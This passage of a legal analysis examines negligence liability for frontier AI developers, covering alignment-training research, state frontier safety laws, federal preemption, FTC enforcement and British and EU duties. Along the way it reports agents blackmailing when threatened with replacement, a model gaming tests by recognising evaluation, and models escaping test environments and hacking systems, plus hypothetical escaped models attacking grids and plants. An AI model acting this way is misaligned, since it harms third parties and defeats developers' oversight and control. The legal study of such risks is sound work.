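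The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI did the right thing, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, which produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a broader audit, whereas training on near copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits.

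*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) gave a less encouraging account of such training. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training generalized poorly and another kind generalized better, but a lawyer could quote either account to a jury.

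No rule sets when ignoring a published method becomes negligent. Choi would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research immediately, and the method was only four months old when the valve burst. A court could consider what the method cost, who else had adopted it, whether others had reproduced the result, and how well it suited the defendant's model.

The method's low cost favours the worker. The advice conversations came to three million tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly the length of two dozen novels and a tiny fraction of a frontier model's training data. The developer would also have to pay people to adapt the method and check that it did not make the agent less useful, but that work is getting cheaper. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for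 ten kinds of alignment failure without reducing the models' general abilities. Anthropic also checked whether the fixes worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the research.

There is less evidence about adoption. Anthropic has applied its new techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This shows that they are practical at full scale, but only at the company that invented them. Other developers may do something similar without disclosing it, and the worker's lawyer could request their training records or question their engineers to find out.

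Replication is incomplete too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced the same kind of misbehaviour by training models on documents about the values they should have. They published their code so that others could repeat the work, but the project came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kutasov was one of its advisers. A court would find a result from a rival developer's own model more persuasive.

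The worker's case is weakest on fit. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and that other companies' models may respond differently. A low score can also be misleading. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had realised it was being tested. An agent might therefore behave worse in a real plant than it did in tests.

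The same uncertainty affects causation. If the method worked as well in the plant as in the best experiments, cutting misbehaviour from 22% to 1%, it would have prevented about 95% of such incidents. If it worked only as well as the first attempt, cutting misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, it would have prevented about a third, and the plaintiff would lose unless she had other evidence. Lindsey's warning came too late to affect what the developer should have known in September, but the developer can still use it on causation, because the bar on hindsight concerns whether the defendant was careless. On causation, a court wants the best evidence available at trial.

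On this evidence, another developer was probably not negligent in September 2026 just because it had not copied Anthropic's method. A developer that knew about the blackmail study and did nothing about that kind of behaviour would be much harder to defend. If a second company reproduced the result on its own models, a developer that still had not adopted such a cheap precaution several months later would need a good explanation, such as a different remedy that worked as well.

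A developer can also be careless in how it uses the research. If it trained its agent on near copies of a safety test and then relied on the agent's excellent score, the worker could point out that Kutasov and colleagues had warned in May against doing this.

### Disputed science and interested witnesses

Developers can object that AI researchers disagree too much for their work to establish what reasonable care requires. Even a single expert's views can support either a developer or a plaintiff. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

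But much of this disagreement concerns how dangerous future AI will be, which a jury rarely has to decide. The worker's case depends on narrower questions, such as whether agents sometimes misbehave when threatened with replacement and whether a certain kind of training helps. Researchers can disagree about the odds of a catastrophe and still agree on the answers to these questions. Jurors also don't need a precise estimate of the risk if the precaution is cheap enough to be worthwhile under every serious expert's estimate. Where competent experts disagree about whether a method works, the developer has, and should have, a good defence.

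AI companies produce much of the evidence themselves, which is a more awkward problem. They choose which experiments to run and publish, and they may design tests with aims other than accuracy. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A defendant could use that to argue that the scenario was built to alarm people and is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic would also gain if courts required its smaller competitors to adopt methods it had already paid to develop.

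A company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own product, so its reports of danger deserve more trust than its reports of safety. The blackmail study is therefore stronger evidence that agents can misbehave than a score near zero is evidence that Anthropic has fixed the problem. A court can also order the developer to hand over unpublished experiments, and outside evaluators can repeat the important ones, but neither check helps if no one has run the experiment.

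## Statutes and official statements as evidence of reasonable care

A legislature can settle in advance a question about reasonable care that experts would otherwise dispute in front of a jury. If a statute requires headlights after dark, no witness needs to testify that using them is a sensible precaution. Few official statements about AI are as definite. Their usefulness to a court depends mainly on whether developers had to follow them and how precisely they specified what developers should do.

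| Type of statement | Can it fix the standard of care? | Can it be evidence of reasonable care? | Can it show that a risk was known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Yes, if it requires a definite precaution against the harm that occurred | Yes | Yes |
| Regulation | In many states | Yes | Yes |
| Official guidance | No | Yes, if an expert can connect it to the facts | Yes |
| Legislative findings | No | Sometimes, if they describe good practice | Yes |
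| Speech | No | Rarely | Yes, but usually only in general terms |

Agencies write regulations under powers granted by a legislature, and states differ on how much weight those regulations carry in a negligence suit. Many states treat them like statutes. The lawyer Derek Goff notes that Nevada courts do not, and New York courts treat the breach of a regulation as only some evidence of negligence.

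### Negligence per se

In *Martin v. Herzog* (New York, 1920), a man was driving a buggy after dark without the lights required by statute when a car hit it and killed him. The trial judge told the jurors that they could count the missing lights against the dead man but did not have to. New York's highest court held that this instruction was wrong. Judge Cardozo wrote that breaking the statute without an excuse was negligence in itself, and that jurors had no power to forgive it.

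Lawyers call this rule negligence per se. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a casebook chapter, explains that the legislature has in effect already specified the right level of care, so courts "borrow" it. Under the usual test, given in section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the defendant must have violated, without excuse, a statute designed to protect against the type of accident that happened, and the victim must belong to the class of people the statute protects.

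The type of accident matters because a statute may require a precaution for a reason unrelated to the plaintiff's loss. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), an English shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and the sea washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading, so the plaintiff could not rely on the breach. Similarly, a law that protects factory workers may not help a burglar who falls into an unguarded machine.

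Section 15 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* lists five excuses for violating a statute. The defendant may have been a child or physically incapacitated, may have taken reasonable care in trying to comply, or may have had no reason to know the facts that made the statute apply. The statute's requirements may have been confusing, or obeying it may have been more dangerous than breaking it. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (New York, 1939), the court excused two pedestrians who walked on the wrong side of a highway because traffic was far heavier on the side the statute prescribed. A frontier developer would most likely argue that it had tried carefully to comply or that a new law was unclear.

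Even a successful argument establishes only breach, and the plaintiff must still prove causation and damage. The effect of a violation varies among the three states that have passed frontier safety laws. In California, breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of carelessness, which a defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. Illinois courts treat a violation as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can counter with its own evidence. New York courts still follow Cardozo's stricter rule for state statutes, under which an unexcused violation is itself negligence.

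### Compliance as a minimum

A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be careless. Section 16 of the Restatement applies this idea to statutes generally. Obeying a relevant statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that the defendant should have done more. As van der Merwe and colleagues put it, courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. (Some legislatures have made compliance a defence, an approach that a later section covers.)

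A defendant is not negligent for failing to take a precaution that a statute prohibited. For instance, if a privacy law barred a developer from showing users' messages to the police, a victim could not win by arguing that the developer should have done so anyway.

The history of California's law helps explain why a developer can lose a case by breaking a statute but can't win one just by obeying it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. If compliance were a complete defence, these bargains would determine how careful a developer had to be, even though none of them was a judgement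 about how much testing a model needs.

Compliance with a rule deserves more weight when the regulator has studied the particular danger and chosen the level of protection. A car maker that meets a detailed federal test for brakes can say that experts have weighed the cost of better brakes against the lives they would save. No American regulator has yet made such a judgment for frontier models.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

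The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the model for the New York and Illinois laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed in July.

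All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its security for model weights, and the risks of using models internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

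| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
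| Private suits for breaking the law | Not mentioned, except for whistleblowers | The law creates none | The law creates none |
| Other legal duties and remedies | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

The wording differs slightly, as California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York also created an office that can write further rules on reporting and publication. In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement from the start of 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties begin. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers.

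None of the three laws requires a particular test or safeguard, or sets a maximum level of risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the documents it requires. A developer could meet the framework duty by publishing a weak framework and following it. The Illinois audits would not change this, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough.

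The frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California limit private enforcement but preserve existing remedies, including ordinary negligence claims. In New York and Illinois, an injured person cannot sue simply because a developer broke the frontier law. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, though employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. A plaintiff who sues for negligence can still ask the court to borrow the statute's requirements as the standard of care. The developer will reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, and that borrowing would let private parties enforce the statute indirectly. Many courts accept borrowing in principle, but a judge who is unsure whether a statute was meant to set a standard of care may find this reply persuasive.

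New York added a clause that protects a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer sued over a criminal's misuse of its model can therefore blame the criminal, subject to the usual rules on causation.

### Which accidents the laws target

To use negligence per se, a plaintiff has to show that the accident was of the type the legislature meant the statute to prevent. The laws require frameworks to deal with "catastrophic risk", which all three define narrowly. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

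The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls outside this definition. It killed or injured roughly 30 people besides the shooter, and the plaintiffs' account of ChatGPT's role fits none of the three kinds of conduct. A power-grid attack in which criminals direct a model at every step also falls outside it, however much damage the attack does, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only those without meaningful human oversight. In such cases the frontier laws, like the rule about sheep pens, were written to prevent a different kind of harm from the one that occurred.

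These plaintiffs could still mention the laws. Hurwitz and Lu observe that a statute can influence a court's view of reasonable conduct even when legislators were concerned with a different harm. A plaintiff could argue that a developer already required to look for catastrophic misuse could have looked for smaller dangers at little extra cost. Jurors would be free to reject that argument about cost.

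### Breaking a disclosure law

In a hypothetical case, an unreleased model escapes from a California developer, attacks a power grid without human direction and does $10 billion of damage. The accident clearly meets SB 53's definition. The grid's owner discovers that the developer never published a framework.

The owner will probably lose an argument based on that omission alone, because publishing a document would not have contained the model. *Brown v. Shyne* (New York, 1926) is a useful comparison. A chiropractor treated a woman without the medical licence he needed, and she became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove careless treatment, since a licence would not by itself have made him more skilful. The grid's owner would have to show that writing or publishing the framework would have changed the developer's behaviour, for example because outside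 experts would have noticed that it had no containment plan. (New York's legislature later made unlicensed medical practice evidence of negligence, which shows that lawmakers can change this result if they want to.)

Suppose instead that the developer had published a framework promising to keep dangerous models on machines with no internet connection, but its engineers left one machine connected and the model escaped through it. This is a much stronger case for negligence per se. SB 53 required the developer to comply with its framework, the framework addressed exactly this danger, and keeping the promise would have prevented the accident. The case also differs from *Wal-Mart v. Wright*, where the store had broken only its own manuals, because this developer has also broken state law.

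The developer's best answer is that it chose the precaution itself, rather than the legislature. No official approved the precaution, and the developer could have removed it by publishing a revised framework and an explanation within 30 days. A competitor that made the same mistake without having made the promise would have broken no law. Treating the violation as conclusive would therefore penalise strict policies, and a company's internal rules do not set the standard for the same reason.

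The parties would also argue about the law's purpose. Its title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, favours the developer, but its definition of a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" favours the grid's owner. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, thinks the search for statutory purpose causes much of the confusion in this area. SB 53 is a good example, because legislators wanted transparency partly to make models safer.

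A court is more likely to admit the broken promise as evidence of carelessness than to treat it as conclusive proof. The difference may not matter much at trial, because jurors would hear that the company had identified the danger, chosen a precaution, publicly promised to use it and then broken the law by not using it.

### Late reports

The duty to report incidents is more specific. If a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, all three laws require it to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control that injures one person counts as a critical safety incident, so this duty does not depend on a billion-dollar loss or 50 casualties.

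Suppose an escaped model injures a worker at a chemical plant on Monday, and the developer learns that day that the model is trying to enter other plants. The developer tells nobody. On Thursday the model causes an explosion at a second plant, which would have disconnected its systems if warned. The second plant's workers can rely on a fixed deadline that the legislature set to protect people in immediate physical danger, so they have a better claim to negligence per se than almost anyone relying on a framework.

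The developer's one textual argument would be that the duty to disclose to an authority that is appropriate "and as required by law" might apply only when some other law also requires the disclosure. A court may well reject that reading because it would leave the 24-hour rule with little effect.

Many near misses need not be reported. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into another company's database. That loss of control would have been reportable under SB 53 only if it had caused death or bodily injury. The law separately covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that stays silent about such an incident may not have broken any reporting law, but a jury could still find the silence careless if it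 left others exposed to the same danger.

### Penalties and paperwork

The laws may influence developers' behaviour more through negligence suits than through their own penalties. In the first section's invented example, a misuse filter costs $20 million a year. If a developer promised to use the filter and then left it out, each state could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation, whereas the expected damages from attacks are $50 million a year. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue more generally that liability strengthens the incentive to obey safety rules, especially where regulators struggle to detect violations.

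The laws also produce evidence. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, the auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request. A court may still be able to order a developer to give its own copy to a plaintiff, although the judge may restrict who sees it.

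Truthful records can also help a careful developer by showing that it tested the model, found the danger and chose a safeguard before anyone was hurt. An audit that found no violations would be good evidence that the developer kept its commitments, but much weaker evidence that those commitments were adequate.

### Legislative findings

Legislatures often begin a statute with findings that explain why they passed it. These findings are not binding, but they can help a plaintiff. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" advanced AI might have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. After the governor signed the bill in September 2025, a frontier developer would struggle to claim that it had never considered these dangers.

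Another finding describes creating, using and publishing safety frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted. A plaintiff suing a developer without a framework could cite this to support an expert's evidence of custom, though the finding does not establish what a good framework contains.

The most interesting legislative finding is that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is close to the Hand formula, under which a larger expected harm justifies a more expensive precaution. New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word, while Illinois passed its law without findings. A plaintiff might present the phrase as a statutory duty of care, but this would read too much into it, because legislators put it among their reasons for acting. The duties they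 imposed include following a published framework, but none specifies how careful that framework must be. The phrase fits better with the clause preserving other remedies. Legislators seem to have assumed that developers already owed due care and that someone else would enforce it.

### The California report and the British list

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. The report took no position on any particular legislation, but it found that evidence had grown in the few months since its March draft that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of their models. It drew partly on companies' own documents, such as a Google report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed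 an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

If a plaintiff wants jurors to accept these findings as true, she must overcome the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. American courts make an exception for factual findings from an official investigation, but it may not cover the findings of independent academics writing at a governor's invitation. The plaintiff can more easily use the report only to show that the developer had been warned. The hearsay rule does not apply to that use, because it does not depend on whether the warning was correct.

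The developer can quote the same report in its defence. Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence on these dangers inconclusive and noted that some experts thought them decades away. They also recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. A developer could therefore argue that its model gave a criminal no information he could not have found online. That argument gets harder to make as models improve, and a developer sued over an accident in late 2026 could not rely on a description of what models could do in mid-2025.

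The report predicts that companies with robust safety practices would be able to reduce their exposure to lawsuits. This is a sensible prediction about how juries react to evidence of care, but it does not give anyone legal protection.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is more specific about precautions, setting out nine processes that include testing for dangerous capabilities, securing model weights, monitoring for misuse and preparing to pause development if safeguards are inadequate. The government stressed that it was not mandating any combination of them, that the document was "for information only", and that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable, so a court could not fairly treat the list as a code that every developer had to follow. The list also does not prove industry custom, because it mixes some companies' existing practices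 with ideas from academics and civil society.

The British list is much better evidence of what people knew in October 2023. Its ninth process is to identify and remove training data likely to give a model dangerous capabilities, which is what Moonshot did with hacking material three years later. The hospital in the earlier hypothetical, suing a developer that had published its weights without filtering the data, needed to show that filtering was already a familiar idea. The list shows this, but it does not help the hospital prove causation, the weaker part of its case.

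### A prime minister's speech

On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from his office, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

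A jury could not use the speech to decide whether a developer had done enough, though reasonable people may agree with every word of it. "Human control" might mean that a person approves each action an agent takes, reviews a sample of its actions afterwards, or can switch it off. These precautions differ greatly in cost, and the speech does not specify which is required. If nations later adopt the compact and spell out what oversight requires, that text could become useful guidance, and a British statute based on it could set a binding standard.

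For now, the speech shows only that the head of a government considered loss of control a serious danger by that date. Developers had been publishing similar warnings for years, so the speech adds little to a plaintiff's evidence of foreseeability. An American judge might exclude it, since jurors could give a prime minister's alarm more weight than it deserves. The defence could also cite a politician who dismisses the danger, and the conflicting statements would not help decide the case.

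### Federal preemption

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, including negligence law made by state judges. Federal law can therefore displace, or preempt, a negligence claim. Congress may do this expressly or by regulating a field so completely that it leaves no room for state law. Federal law can also preempt a state rule that conflicts with it, either because a company could not obey both or because the state rule would obstruct Congress's purpose.

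Whether a federal statute blocks a negligence claim depends heavily on the exact wording of its express preemption clause. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during heart surgery. The device had federal approval, and Congress had barred states from imposing different safety "requirements" on such devices. The Supreme Court held that these included duties under negligence law, so the claim failed. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Congress had barred any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules, but the Court read that phrase as covering only statutes and regulations and let her husband's claim proceed. The Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not block the claim either.

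A clause that preserves lawsuits helps plaintiffs, but federal regulation can still bar their claims. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned a 1987 car with no driver's airbag. The federal statute preserved common-law liability, but regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court held that the claim was barred because a negligence rule requiring airbags would defeat that choice. A federal AI regulator that let developers choose between misuse filters and closer monitoring of accounts might unintentionally create the same defence.

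Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally bars suits that treat an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Developers cannot count on it to block claims about a chatbot's answers, because their own model generated those answers.

Congress has considered broader preemption for AI but has not enacted it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking advisers to propose a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot by itself abolish a victim's negligence claim. The text of SB 53 allows for the possibility that federal law may displace it, but the act remains in force until that happens.

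In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. Under it, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

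If the new wording preempts state "requirements" on frontier safety, developers will cite *Riegel* and argue that it preempts negligence claims too. If it preempts only state statutes and regulations and preserves common-law claims, SB 53 and its counterparts might be displaced while the duty of reasonable care remains. Victims could then no longer argue that a developer had violated those statutes, but they could still use the developer's published framework as evidence. They might also be able to rely on a new federal standard, because most courts apply negligence per se to violations of federal safety rules as well as state ones.

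Bommasani and colleagues describe how weaker federal rules preempted some of the states' efforts to respond to the harms of smoking. A federal AI law that required only disclosure but preempted negligence claims could have a similar result. Developers would have to describe their precautions to the public, but people injured by a model could not ask a jury whether those precautions were good enough.

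## Reasonable care as a duty enforced by regulators

A regulator can enforce reasonable care even when nobody could win a negligence suit. In July 2026, models under test at the UK AI Security Institute attacked real people and organisations but did no damage that anyone could sue over. A regulator with suitable powers could still have investigated whether the test was careless.

A regulator does not usually have to find a victim or prove that carelessness caused an injury, so it can act while a developer is still testing a model. It can demand documents without suing first, and it can often order a company to change its practices. Any money the company has to pay is normally a penalty that goes to the state, and its size depends on the violation or the company's wealth. An injured person may still have to sue for compensation.

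Regulatory enforcement changes the developer's incentives. In the first section's invented example, a misuse filter costs $20 million a year, and without it there is a 0.5% yearly chance of an attack. A developer that skips the filter would go 200 years, on average, before an attack gave anyone a reason to sue. If a regulator has a 50% chance each year of discovering the omission, any penalty above $40 million makes the filter the cheaper choice. At a 10% chance, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. The $1 million cap on first penalties in the American state frontier laws is far too low to have this effect.

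The drawback is that enforcement depends on the regulator. A victim with a good case can usually find a lawyer, but an agency with a small staff has to pass over most of the cases it might investigate, and politicians can press it to drop the others.

### Flexible duties, detailed rules and licences

Instead of imposing a duty of reasonable care, a legislature that wants safer models could write a detailed rule, for example that a misuse filter must block 99% of the dangerous requests in a specified test. Developers would know exactly what to do, and an inspector could check compliance quickly. But a rule covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, and developers could tune their filters to the test.

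Another option is to require a licence. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Licensing can stop a dangerous product before it reaches anyone, but the regulator has to know enough to judge each product, and the review delays good products too. A licence to release a model would also not prevent accidents during testing before release.

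Under a duty of reasonable care, the developer chooses its own precautions and the regulator can challenge them. The duty covers new dangers without any change in the law. But the developer may not learn whether its precautions were good enough until the regulator objects.

### The FTC and data security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced reasonable data security for more than twenty years under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices but does not mention data. Under a definition Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The last condition makes the test similar to the Hand formula.

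The first cases concerned broken promises. Eli Lilly, a drug company, settled with the FTC in 2002 after an employee's email revealed the addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders about taking Prozac. In 2005 the FTC went further and accused a chain of stores, BJ's Wholesale Club, of unfairness without alleging that it had deceived anyone. According to the complaint, BJ's kept card details longer than it needed them and left them unencrypted and accessible with default passwords. BJ's settled without admitting fault and agreed to set up a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for 20 years.

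By 2015 the FTC had brought more than 50 data security cases, and nearly all of them had ended in settlements. Each complaint listed what the FTC thought the company had done wrong. Lawyers read the complaints much as they read court decisions, and advised their clients to encrypt card numbers, change default passwords and delete data they no longer needed. The FTC also published a guide for businesses that drew similar lessons from the cases. In this way "reasonable" security came to have a fairly definite meaning, although few judges had examined it.

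Hackers entered the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole card details from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the FTC could treat poor data security as an unfair practice. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. The court answered that the statute calls for weighing the probable harm to consumers against the cost of better security, and that a company with Wyndham's alleged failings could have foreseen, after two breaches, that it would fail that test.

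The court also agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's settlement orders were of little use as guidance, because the companies that settled had admitted no liability, though it thought the published complaints could have warned Wyndham. It accepted that there would be borderline cases. A developer accused of omitting a novel safeguard would have a better argument that it lacked notice than a hotel company accused of omitting firewalls.

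*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limited the orders the FTC can issue. An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonable" security programme. Another appeals court assumed that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice but threw out the order because it did not require or prohibit any specific action. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have to hear rival experts argue about each missing precaution and would end up managing the company's security. The FTC has since written more specific orders that require measures such as encryption, staff training and yearly reports to the board.

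An FTC order aimed at a frontier developer would therefore have to name its precautions, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet. The agency would also struggle to act on the risk of rare catastrophes. In an earlier, provisional ruling in the LabMD case, the appeals court doubted that an improbable injury could be "likely", however severe. On that reading, a practice that created a 0.5% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack might not count as unfair. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, though it can seek penalties from one that violates an existing order.

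### Workplace safety in Britain

British workplace law deals with low probabilities better, because it forbids exposing people to risk. Until the 1970s, separate statutes set detailed rules for factories, mines, shops and other workplaces. In 1972, a committee under Lord Robens reported that there was too much such law and that it led people to treat safety as the inspectors' business. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure the safety of their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to protect outsiders affected by their business to the same extent.

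Breaking these general duties is a crime, whether or not anyone gets hurt. In a 1993 case, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, which had let the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease grow in a cooling system. The court ruled this way because the public had been at risk, and the prosecution did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. Inspectors can also order an employer, without going to court, to fix a problem by a certain date or to stop a dangerous activity immediately.

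The usual explanation of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil case under an older mining statute. A miner was killed when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed, and his widow sued. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. The owner must make this comparison before any accident, and must prove the disproportion if a case reaches court. The Coal Board lost because it had not proved it.

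A precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents is optional under the Hand formula but compulsory under *Edwards*. No statute specifies how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the nuclear inspectors suggested that costs could reach up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, and two to ten times for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk. The table applies a factor of ten to the invented example's release delay, which costs $400 million and cuts the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points.

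| Size of the harm | Loss the delay prevents | Cost as a multiple of benefit | Required by the Hand formula? | Required if "gross" means more than ten times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | 40 | No | No |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 4 | No | Yes |
| $200 billion | $200 million | 2 | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The Hand formula requires the delay once the harm reaches $400 billion. A factor of ten lowers that threshold to $40 billion, and a factor of three to about $133 billion.

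The burden of proof may matter as much as the multiplier. In the first section, the developer's expert thought the filter would prevent $3 million of expected loss and the plaintiff's expert thought $300 million. An American plaintiff has to persuade the jury that her expert is nearer the truth, whereas a British employer has to persuade the court that it could not reasonably have done more. In Britain, missing evidence therefore counts against the employer, which could have collected it. The British rule suits frontier AI because the developer holds most of the information. Even if the court accepted the developer's own figure, the developer might still have to buy the $20 million filter, because it would cost less than seven times the expected loss it prevented.

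An economist would object that spending $4 to prevent $1 of harm is wasteful, since the same money might save more lives elsewhere. One answer is that estimates of rare dangers are often far too low, and a safety margin guards against that error. Another is Wright's principle that people should not impose substantial risks on others merely because they gain more than the others lose.

Employee deaths at work in Britain have fallen by more than four-fifths since 1974. Much of the fall reflects the decline of mining and heavy industry, and countries with different laws have also become safer, so the figures don't prove that the flexible duty worked better than detailed rules would have. But they are good evidence that industry can function under a general duty with criminal penalties. British regulators have also added much detail over the years through regulations and approved codes of practice.

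### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act applies a flexible duty directly to frontier developers. It puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

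Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The companies must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers the rules address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act does not set a maximum acceptable level for any of these risks.

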